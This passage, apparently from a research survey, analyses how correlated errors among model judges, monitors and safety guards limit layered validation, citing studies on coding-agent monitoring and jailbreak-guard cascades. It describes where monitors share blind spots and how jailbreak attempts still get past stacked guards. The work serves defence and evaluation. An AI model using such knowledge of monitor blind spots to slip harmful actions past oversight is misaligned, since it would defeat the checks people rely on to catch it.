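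The gold program was essential for detecting errors that the other programs shared. Two earlier experiments had treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, so they couldn't detect an error that both programs made. Tests of validators have the same problem if they use agreement between judges instead of correct labels.

### Measuring error correlation

To measure shared errors, a tester runs every validator on the same labelled outputs. For each validator, the tester records a 1 where its verdict disagrees with the label and a 0 where it agrees, then calculates the correlation between each pair of validators. For lists of 0s and 1s, this correlation is the phi coefficient. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two error rates and $p_{12}$ for the share of outputs on which both validators err,

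$$\varphi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Phi is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the validators err on exactly the same outputs. In the first section's example, two validators each missed 10% of bad outputs. At the error ratio from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they would both miss the same 7.7% of bad outputs, so their phi is (0.077 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.74.

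The average phi over all pairs, $\bar\varphi$, gives the effective number of validators, which is how many independent validators would carry as much information as the $k$ in use:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $k$ verdicts divides the error variance by $k$ if the errors are independent, but only by $k_{\text{eff}}$ if they are correlated. The two validators with a phi of 0.74 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones.

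*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, to language models acting as judges. The mean correlation was 0.391. The table shows what that and some other correlations imply for panels of different sizes.

| Mean correlation | 3 validators | 5 validators | 9 validators | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
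| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit is one divided by the mean correlation. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives the same formula for judges that give scores. It describes correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 as typical, which is why it uses panels of three.

The tester should calculate phi separately for bad and good outputs, because a combined figure can mislead. Suppose two validators each miss 50% of bad outputs and raise false alarms on 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the test set is bad, phi over the whole set is still 0.25, because both validators err more often on the bad half. When bad outputs are rare, the combined figure mostly reflects shared false alarms and is a poor measure of shared misses.

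Phi can also be well below 1 when one validator's errors include all of the other's. For the Virginia and Irvine programs with 323 shared failures, phi is only 0.59, because the Irvine program failed almost three times as often. The number of shared errors should therefore appear beside phi.

Averaging phi over pairs also hides which validators duplicate each other. For example, three identical validators and one independent one have a mean phi of 0.5 and an effective number of 1.6. Removing two of the identical validators raises the effective number to 2.

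A low mean phi doesn't rule out a shared blind spot either. Ten validators might each miss 20% of bad outputs, with 1% of bad outputs containing a fault that none of the ten can detect. If their errors are otherwise independent, phi is only about 0.04 and the effective number is 7.3. But that 1% still gets past all ten, so using them in series can't reduce the share of bad outputs missed below 1%. The tester should therefore also count the outputs on which every validator was wrong.

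Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. But those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made about 65 to 100 errors on that many items. A validator that errs on 5% of outputs would have to check about 1,300 to 2,000 outputs to make as many errors.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

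Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI and SNLI contain different sentences for the same task. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better fits a situation, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chat answers. The last column of the table shows how a majority vote would perform in a simulation where judges with the same error patterns err independently.

| Dataset | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
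|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors. Treating a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore badly underestimate the risk of error.

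The comparison with the best judge is demanding because nobody can identify that judge without labels. The best judge also differed between datasets. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. On MNLI, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the average judge on 67.5%, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. A team can skip the panel if it has enough labels to choose a good judge. Otherwise, it may still benefit from voting.

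Kohli tried several ways to make the judges less alike. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the judges' outputs left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason step by step before answering reduced it to 1.94, apparently because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

Keeping only the best judge from each family gave an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 across sets of seven drawn from the nine. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Accuracy rose when Kohli dropped any one of six judges, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 percentage points.

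### How much the contested labels explain

People often disagree about natural language inference, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, the most common human answer got less than half of the votes. On average, 35% of people chose the same answer as the panel.

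However, contested labels can't account for most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges' effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the hundred human answers to each item. The draws were independent, so the simulated people's errors were correlated only to the extent that some items were more contested than others. Their effective number was 4.0 to 5.8, which corresponds to a mean phi of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges on the same three datasets.

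The effective number of judges was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers that don't depend on a vote. Part of the reason may be position bias, as all nine judges leaned towards whichever answer was labeled "A".

A more serious limit is that in every task, the judges chose between only two or three labels. Kohli acknowledges that correlations could differ when judges review code or assess long answers. The panels also contained only language models, so the results don't apply to panels that combine different kinds of validators, such as a model judge and a test suite.

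### Mixing models or rerunning one

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about combining models. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, tested 16 mostly newer models as monitors of coding agents. It inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 agent runs. The models scored the severity of each failure from 1 to 10, and Apollo averaged the scores from different combinations of models.

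Averaging scores from different models consistently worked better than averaging several runs of one model. Averaging repeated runs reduces a model's random variation but not its bias, whereas different models can have biases that partly cancel. For example, the Claude models tended to score severity low, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score it high. Even with small models, a second call was almost always more useful if it went to a different model.

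Apollo measured quality by how closely a model's ranking of the runs matched a reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92.

These gains are small and may be overstated. Apollo chose the best pair and trio after seeing the results, out of the 120 pairs and 560 trios that 16 models allow. The reference scores also came from language models, which were told about the inserted failures and reviewed the scores in several stages. Apollo revised this process until it matched the researchers' own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. But an average of several models may resemble the reference simply because several models produced it.

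The main results of the two studies don't conflict, because Kohli compared a panel with its best member, whereas Apollo Research compared a mixed panel with repeated runs of one model. If a second run repeats nearly all of the first run's errors, the two runs are equivalent to little more than one judge, while two different judges with Kohli's mean correlation are equivalent to 1.44 independent judges.

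Apollo's best trio beat its best single model, but most of Kohli's full panels did not beat theirs. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kohli's MNLI panel would also have beaten its best judge, by 73.3% to 71.8%. Both gains depend on choosing the members after seeing the results.

The studies conflict on whether it helps to use models from different developers. Apollo found that scoring errors had correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At a correlation of 0.78, two judges provide about as much information as 1.12 independent judges. The Gemini models showed no comparable correlation with each other. On MNLI, Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. But the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet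 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60.

Kohli had only two pairs in which both models came from the same developer, and neither pair was from Anthropic, so this is weak evidence against a family effect. Choosing a second judge from another developer is therefore still a sensible precaution. Apollo also found that larger models agreed more with each other, even across developers, so a panel of leading models may be less diverse than it looks.

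### Aggregation that allows for shared errors

If judges share errors, a method that discounts their agreement might work better than majority voting. Kohli tried three alternatives. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, assuming the errors are independent. Another method gave more accurate judges more weight. Across the four datasets, these two closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The third method, which chose weights based on the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that better aggregation can't fix it.

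Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, got better results from a method that models how judges vote together. Let $v_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags an output and 0 if it accepts. The method calculates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{votes})} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\, v_j v_k$$

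and rejects the output if the result is positive. The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adjusts for each pair of judges that both flag the output. If two judges tend to flag the same outputs mainly when those outputs are good, $b_{jk}$ is negative, and their shared flag counts for less than two separate ones. If they vote together equally strongly on good and bad outputs, $b_{jk}$ is zero, and the correlation affects only the weights and the constant.

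An algorithm estimates these numbers from unlabelled votes. With six judges, there are 43 of them, counting each judge's tendencies and each pair's correlation separately for good and bad outputs, plus the base rate. The table compares the method with voting on three tasks.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Method that models dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
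| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains cast doubt on the general conclusion that aggregation can't help, though they don't contradict Kohli's measurements, which covered other methods and tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example in which every judge flags half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones. The judges largely disagree on a good output, but most of them vote the same way on a bad one, whether to flag it or accept it. Individual judges and majority votes are therefore useless, but a rule that rejects outputs on which the judges strongly agree makes almost no mistakes once there are enough judges. The effective number would be low here even though the votes contain nearly all the information needed to tell good outputs from bad.

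Real judges are unlikely to behave so neatly. The published comparison also uses voting rules as the baseline and omits the best single judge, which was harder to beat in Kohli's tests. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend starting with a simple vote, checking whether the judges' errors remain correlated, and moving to the larger model only if they do. A small labelled set can then show whether the extra complexity helped.

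Acharya and colleagues address a different problem, in which one judge fails badly while the others work normally. For instance, software that can't read a judge's answer may record a score of zero. In one benchmark, this happened in 3.4% of cases on average and in 33% for the smallest judge. One extreme score can distort an average, so the paper uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It tolerates such failures if they affect fewer than half of the judges, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

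### Errors shared with the generator

A validator can also make the same errors as the generator, especially if both are the same model. A panel won't catch those errors if its other members make them too.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated errors that a model can't recognise from errors that it can recognise but leaves alone in its own work. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the relative drop between the two:

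$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success when the error is in the model's own response}}{\text{success when the error is in the user's message}}$$

Across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of errors in trivial questions when they came from the user, but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Tsui links this to their training data, which contains many examples of a model correcting itself.

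Showing a model its answer in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, didn't help with most of the real errors that Tsui tested. The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and showed them to the same models as a user's work, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. They may have lacked the knowledge to solve the problem, in which case changing the apparent author wouldn't matter.

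The results for real errors come from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better. The test was also harder than validation, because the model had to produce the right answer, while a validator only has to reject a wrong one. The true catch rate could therefore be higher than 10.8%. Even so, planted errors were generally easier to correct than real ones, much as Mohammadi's planted faults were easier to catch.

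A tester can look for shared errors by having two validators check the bad outputs of two generators on the same tasks. Suppose a validator built on the same model as generator A misses 30% of A's bad outputs and 15% of B's. The validator may make the same mistakes as A, or A's errors may be harder to spot. If a validator built on an unrelated model misses 15% of both, shared mistakes are the more likely explanation. If it also misses A's bad outputs at twice the rate of B's, A's errors are probably harder for any validator to catch, and replacing the first validator with the second may not help much.

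## Estimating what one more validator will add

If a second validator makes most of the same errors as the first, it adds less than its own error rates suggest. Someone deciding whether to add it needs to estimate how many more bad outputs it will catch and how many more good ones it will reject. These estimates are simplest to calculate if the validators' errors are independent, and that case is a useful benchmark because it is usually too optimistic.

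### The gain from independent gates

The odds that an output is good are the number of good outputs for each bad one. A validator keeps a share $1-a$ of the good outputs and a share $1-c$ of the bad ones, where $a$ is its false-alarm rate and $c$ its catch rate. So

$$\text{odds after checking} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that when validators in series err independently, each one multiplies the odds by its ratio. The validator in the first section's example has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, so it raises the odds from 99 to about 940. A second, independent validator with the same ratio would raise them to about 8,900.

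Aksu gives an example with a much weaker generator, which is right 55% of the time. Each gate accepts 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, a ratio of 4. Accuracy after checking is 83.0% with one gate, 95.1% with two, 98.7% with three and 99.92% with five. The failure rate falls exponentially as gates are added, so making the target ten times as strict requires only one or two more.

The five gates together also have a high false alarm rate. Only a third of good outputs pass all five, so a system that regenerates rejected outputs needs between five and six attempts, on average, for each output it releases.

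*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) reports similar gains from a simulation, in which accuracy rose from 55% to 98% with two gates and to 99.9% with four. The simulation draws its verdicts from a mathematical model of validators, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test any real validator. The paper also proves that if all the gates read the same evidence, together they can't do better than the best possible decision from that evidence.

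### Repeated votes with regeneration

You can get more verdicts by running the same model judge several times. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a version called repeated checking with regeneration. Several runs of a language model vote on an output, and the system releases it if enough approve. Otherwise, the generator produces another output. The votes can differ because the model samples its text at random.

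Watts and Sokol tested the design on two narrow tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a quadratic equation, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as a customer-service assistant that had to keep a password secret from an attacker. To measure approval rates, they ran 50 checks on each of 100 maths answers and 50 customer-service replies. They then ran the full system with six checkers until it had released 1,000 outputs for each task.

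| | Maths answer | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Checkers' approval of bad outputs | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Checkers' approval of good outputs | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Predicted failures, using average approval rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failures, using each output's own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured failures | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The checks clearly helped, although in the maths task each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

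The paper states that an output needed four approvals out of six, but the predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% follow from the measured approval rates only if three were enough. Requiring four would give about 3.7% and 0.35%. In the 2024 version, Watts and Sokol regenerated an output after four disapprovals, so three approvals were enough. Both versions report the same results for the password task, so the measured failure rates probably come from the three-approval rule.

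The first prediction assumes that all bad outputs are equally likely to be approved. The second assumes that some are more convincing than others, and that these make up most of the bad outputs that get through. The two predictions are fairly close with six votes but diverge as the system becomes stricter. In the maths task, each tenfold cut in failures adds an estimated 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer under the first prediction, and 9.9 times under the second.

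Watts and Sokol extrapolate from the second method to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked maths answer. A hundred sampled answers can't support that figure, which holds only if the output with the highest approval rate, out of everything the generator might produce, is a good one. Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially with cost under this condition, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible outputs is enormous. If the checkers approve a rare bad output more often than any good one, a small sample probably won't contain it, but it will make up a growing share of what the system releases as voting gets stricter.

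### Why each further gate adds less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how validators perform in series when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a generator produces 100 bad outputs, and a validator has a 10% chance of accepting each of 50 of them and a 50% chance of accepting each of the rest. Its average miss rate is 30%.

The first gate lets through about 5 of the easy errors and 25 of the deceptive ones, so five out of six errors that reach the second gate are deceptive. The second gate accepts 13 of these 30, or 43%, and a third would accept about 48% of those 13. The acceptance rate rises, even though the validator is no worse, because earlier gates have already removed most of the errors it is good at catching. If every error had been equally deceptive, each gate would have accepted 30% of the errors that reached it.

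Han extends this to errors of every degree of deceptiveness. The chance that the validator accepts a particular error follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers then determine the result, the average miss rate $q$ and the correlation $\varphi$ between two verdicts on the same bad output. This is the phi coefficient from the previous section, calculated on bad outputs only. After $j$ gates, the next one accepts a share

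$$\frac{qs + j}{s + j}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\varphi} - 1$$

of the remaining errors. This share starts at $q$ and climbs towards 1.

In Han's main example, half of the outputs are good, each gate accepts 30% of errors on average, the correlation is 0.3 and there are no false alarms. The formula gives the second column of the table, and multiplying the shares for successive gates gives the third.

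| Gates | Errors accepted by the last gate | Errors that pass every gate | Accuracy after checking | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 15.3% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 9.5% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The independence assumption gives the right answer for one validator, so testing a single validator won't show that the assumption is wrong. With five validators, it underestimates failures by a factor of about 20, and with ten, by a factor of about 3,000. Failures still fall as you add validators, but much more slowly than the assumption predicts. Once there are many validators, doubling their number cuts failures only to about a third.

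Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one test, Han simulated 4,000 errors with the correlation from the table and estimated the model's parameters from eight verdicts on each. The fitted model predicted an accuracy of 95.4% after five gates, close to the true 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the distribution that the theory assumes, and real errors may not.

The theory also treats the gates as interchangeable. This fits repeated runs of one judge, or several judges with the same weaknesses, but it is only a rough approximation for validators that work in different ways, such as a test suite and a model judge. Errors that reach later gates are generally harder to catch, and this doesn't depend on the beta distribution.

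### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In the table, accuracy would eventually approach 100%, because every error has some chance of being caught. If the validators share a blind spot, it levels off sooner. Let $b$ be the base rate and $z$ the share of bad outputs that no gate ever catches. Without false alarms, the highest accuracy that any number of gates can reach is

$$\frac{1-b}{1-b+bz}$$

Suppose 90% of outputs are good and the validators never catch 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good and 100 are bad, and 5 of the bad ones always get through. Accuracy among the accepted outputs can't exceed 900 / 905, or about 99.45%. A team that needs 99.9% won't reach it by adding more validators of the same kind.

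The ceiling can be even lower. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the bad comments on students' programs got past all 14 validators. Even if those validators had never rejected a good comment, using them all in series would have raised accuracy from 92.4% to only 97.9%.

It is hard to tell a complete blind spot from a nearly complete one. Han simulated two cases in which 10% of errors were very deceptive. The validator always accepted these errors in one case and accepted them 97% of the time in the other. With half of the outputs good, accuracy has a ceiling of 91% in the first case and no ceiling in the second. The results looked nearly identical after five verdicts on each error, and it took about 50 to separate them. A few repeated verdicts are therefore enough to predict the effect of the next few gates, but not where accuracy will level off.

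A higher ceiling requires a validator with different blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four validators with independent blind spots and let any one of them reject an output. The blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40, but each query required four calls. The improvement is large, but the simulation assumes independence, which is difficult to find in practice.

### When false alarms make another gate harmful

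An extra validator can add false alarms without detecting anything new. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used up to three classifiers to detect changes in the inputs to a safety system, and any one of them could raise the alarm. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and so did all three together. Adding the third could only have raised the false-alarm rate or left it unchanged. The paper didn't make each classifier stricter to keep the combined false-alarm rate constant, so even the gain from the second is probably overstated.

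Adding more gates can also lower the accuracy of the outputs that pass. A gate raises accuracy only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining good outputs than of the remaining bad ones. This may be easy for the first gate, but the bad outputs that reach the sixth have already passed five others.

In Han's example, half of the outputs are good at the start. The validator accepts 67% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones on average. Some good outputs are more likely to pass than others, for example because they use familiar wording.

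| Gates | Good outputs that pass every gate | Accuracy after checking | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 46% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 18% | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 62.3% | Nearly 100% |

The fifth gate accepts 75.0% of the remaining good outputs and 74.2% of the remaining bad ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% of the remaining good outputs and 77.7% of the bad ones, so accuracy begins to fall. If the gates' errors are independent, adding a gate that accepts good outputs more often than bad ones on average always raises accuracy, but if the errors are correlated, only the first such gate is guaranteed to raise it.

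A false-alarm rate of one third is unusually high. If each gate instead rejected 5% of the good outputs that reached it, with errors as in Han's first example, accuracy would keep rising until the 32nd gate, but by then the system would have rejected about 80% of its good outputs. When validators have few false alarms, the loss of good outputs is therefore a reason to stop adding more long before accuracy falls.

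When a system regenerates rejected outputs, each false alarm triggers a new attempt, which may produce a bad output that passes. Han's suggestion that false alarms only lead to extra attempts leaves out this risk. If attempts are independent draws from the same mix, regeneration doesn't change the share of released outputs that are good.

Even one gate can do harm if there is no second attempt. In a study by Iyengar, a language model scored a coding agent's patches before release. With one patch per bug, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and nothing replaced them.

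False alarms can also be concentrated on a few tasks. In *VerifierBench*, some of the model-written checking programs rejected every output for their task, good or bad. These programs caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. Regenerating the output doesn't help with such a task, because the program will reject every attempt. An average false-alarm rate would not reveal this cause.

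### When more votes lower accuracy

Majority voting can recover good outputs that one judge would reject, but it can also accept bad outputs that one judge would catch. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts nearly every output that more than half of the calls would accept, including bad ones, and rejects nearly all the rest.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when this hurts. Let $T_1$ and $F_1$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a single call accepts, and $T_k$ and $F_k$ the shares that a majority of $k$ calls accepts. More calls lower the accuracy after checking if

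$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In words, they hurt when they raise acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones.

Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight model judges, with each call sent to a randomly chosen judge. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of about 1.05, and for right answers from 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of about 1.03. If half of the answers are right, the eight extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are right from 64.7% to 64.1%.

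Adding votes can raise accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are right, even when more wrong answers are accepted too. Suppose 40% of answers are right, and the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 47% with a single call to 60% with many votes. If each right answer has a 60% chance of being accepted on any call, many votes will accept nearly all of them, and accuracy rises from 46.0% to 52.6%. If instead every call accepts the same 90% of right answers, voting can't recover the other 10%, and accuracy falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

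The averages for MATH-500 combine easy and hard problems. When Iyengar checked the condition separately for each problem, nine calls lowered the attainable accuracy on 61% of them, but the mean barely changed (0.717 versus 0.718). The whole system's measured success changed by −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so extra calls were closer to useless than harmful on this benchmark. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so there was little that a vote could correct.

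The same judges didn't meet the condition on GPQA's science questions. Nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. The system's success rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many candidate answers it could choose from. So whether to add votes depends on the task as well as the judges.

*SLMJury* (2026) found almost no gain from voting among good small judges. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of answers. Among the ten possible three-judge panels from the top five judges, the best scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%, with three times as many model runs as a single judge. The best panel was picked after the results were known, so its gain of 0.06 points may be luck.

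### A rule for adding a validator

The decision depends on the outputs that the current system accepts. Let $b'$ be the share of them that are bad, $c'$ the share of those bad outputs that the new validator would reject, and $a'$ the share of the accepted good outputs that it would reject. Let $H$ be the harm from releasing a bad output, $L$ the loss from rejecting a good one, and $K$ the cost of running the validator on one output, including the cost of delay. For a new gate in series, the validator is worth adding if

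$$b'c'H > (1-b')\,a'L + K$$

Suppose the validator in the first section's example checked 10,000 outputs, of which 1% were bad, and accepted 9,415, including 10 bad ones. Running a second validator with the same error rates costs one cent per output. Each false alarm costs 50 cents in extra work, and each bad output released costs $100. If the two validators' false alarms are independent, the second rejects about 470 good outputs, which costs about $235. Running it on the 9,415 accepted outputs costs another $94, for a total of about $329.

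If the two validators also missed bad outputs independently, the second would catch 9 of the 10 and prevent $900 of harm, so it would be worth adding. But at the rate of shared errors reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, it would catch only about 2.3 and prevent $230. It would then be worth adding only if each bad output did more than about $143 of harm.

Delay depends on how the validators are arranged as well as how many there are. Running them in sequence saves money, but their delays add up, whereas running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest one.

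When the new validator joins a vote, the inequality for a gate no longer applies, because an extra vote can also release outputs that the old system blocked. The team should compare the whole system's total harm, false alarms and costs before and after the change.

### Estimating the gain from a pilot

A team can estimate $b'$, $c'$ and $a'$ from a labelled pilot. It collects good and bad outputs from its own generator and runs both the current system and the candidate on all of them. The relevant catch rate is the candidate's rate on the bad outputs that the current system accepted, not on all bad outputs.

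Running a new validator on known-good outputs before the full pilot may eliminate a bad candidate without spending money on labels. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 4% to 44% of correct programs. Keeping only the suites that passed a check on known-correct solutions cut the false-alarm rate to 5% or less, although fewer suites remained.

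Repeated verdicts from a model judge can directly estimate how much running the same judge again will add. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of bad outputs on its first run and 15% on both runs. The second run then accepts half of the bad outputs that the first run accepted, rather than the 30% expected if the runs were independent. According to Han, two verdicts per bad output are enough to estimate the correlation between runs. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact one. A second run adds nothing if the validator always gives the same verdict on the same output.

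For a different validator, the estimate can be very uncertain because few bad outputs get past the current system. If a pilot contains 300 bad outputs and the current system misses 10%, only 30 remain to test the candidate. If the candidate catches 7 of them, its catch rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 41%. In the dollar example, it would then prevent between roughly $120 and $410 of harm, which could be less or more than its $329 cost. The team would need more labelled errors, or a much better candidate, to choose confidently.

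The results should also be kept separate by task. Iyengar found that judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Predictions from average error rates put the gain from nine calls on GPQA at two to three times the real gain. When Iyengar used each pilot question's own candidate answers and verdicts, the predictions came within 0.2 points of the real gains.

*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing which validator to call next. It estimates how much information each candidate would add to the existing verdicts, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, divides by cost and calls the validator with the highest result. The system stops when it is confident enough or when no remaining call would add enough information for its cost. In a comparison at a fixed total budget, this policy averaged 3.4 calls per output and reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy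 on good and bad outputs) of 65.4%, compared with 63.8% for five calls on every output. Most of the evidence comes from simulated errors, so it supports the form of the rule better than the size of the gain. Unlike the dollar calculation, the rule also does not account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The money for another validator could instead pay for generating more answers. On GPQA, where extra judge calls helped, always using nine calls was still 3.8 points worse on average than the best split of the same budget between generating and checking answers, and always using one was 2.6 points worse. Iyengar's method used a labelled pilot to choose the split and came within 0.02 points of the best.

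A validator that adds little on average may still be valuable on a few outputs. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss a validator that helps mainly when one vote would change the panel's decision. The paper describes an earlier system that calls a logic solver only when five models split three to two. A team can test for this in the pilot by counting the candidate's catches and false alarms separately for close votes. If most of the gain comes from close votes, running the validator only on those outputs keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the runs.

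## What stronger and layered validators achieved in practice

A team that wants fewer misses can add another validator, or replace an existing one with a validator that is larger or reads more of the conversation. Several studies from 2026 measured the effects of these choices. Most of these studies concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse.

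### Up to four guards on the same output

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 jailbreak attacks. Many of the defences are guards, models that block harmful prompts or answers. The main comparison used five of the attacks, 100 harmful requests and two older target models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An attack had between 5 and 80 attempts at each request, and it succeeded if any attempt produced an answer that a judge model classified as harmful.

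The table shows Luo and Han's results as they added guards that read the prompt and the answer together, with any one guard able to block. The last column multiplies the shares of attack success that remained when each guard was used alone. On its own, Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by 67.0%, WildGuard by 70.8%, GuardReasoner by 67.2% and YuFeng-XGuard by 15.8%.

| Guards on the output | Measured cut in attack success | Cut predicted by multiplying |
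|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Plus WildGuard | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Plus GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Plus YuFeng-XGuard | 87.6% | 97.3% |

One guard cut attack success to 33.0% of its original level. Adding a second cut it to 16.3%, a third to 13.3%, and a fourth to 12.4%. The result with four guards is more than four times what you would get by multiplying together the fractions of attack success that each guard leaves on its own.

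The prediction is approximate because these figures aren't miss rates for single outputs. A request counts as a failure if any of many attempts gets through, so a guard that blocks a fair share of attempts can appear useless. Used alone, the small guard Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce one attack's success rate on Vicuna, but adding it to WildGuard, with both reading only the prompt, cut that rate from 60% to 43%.

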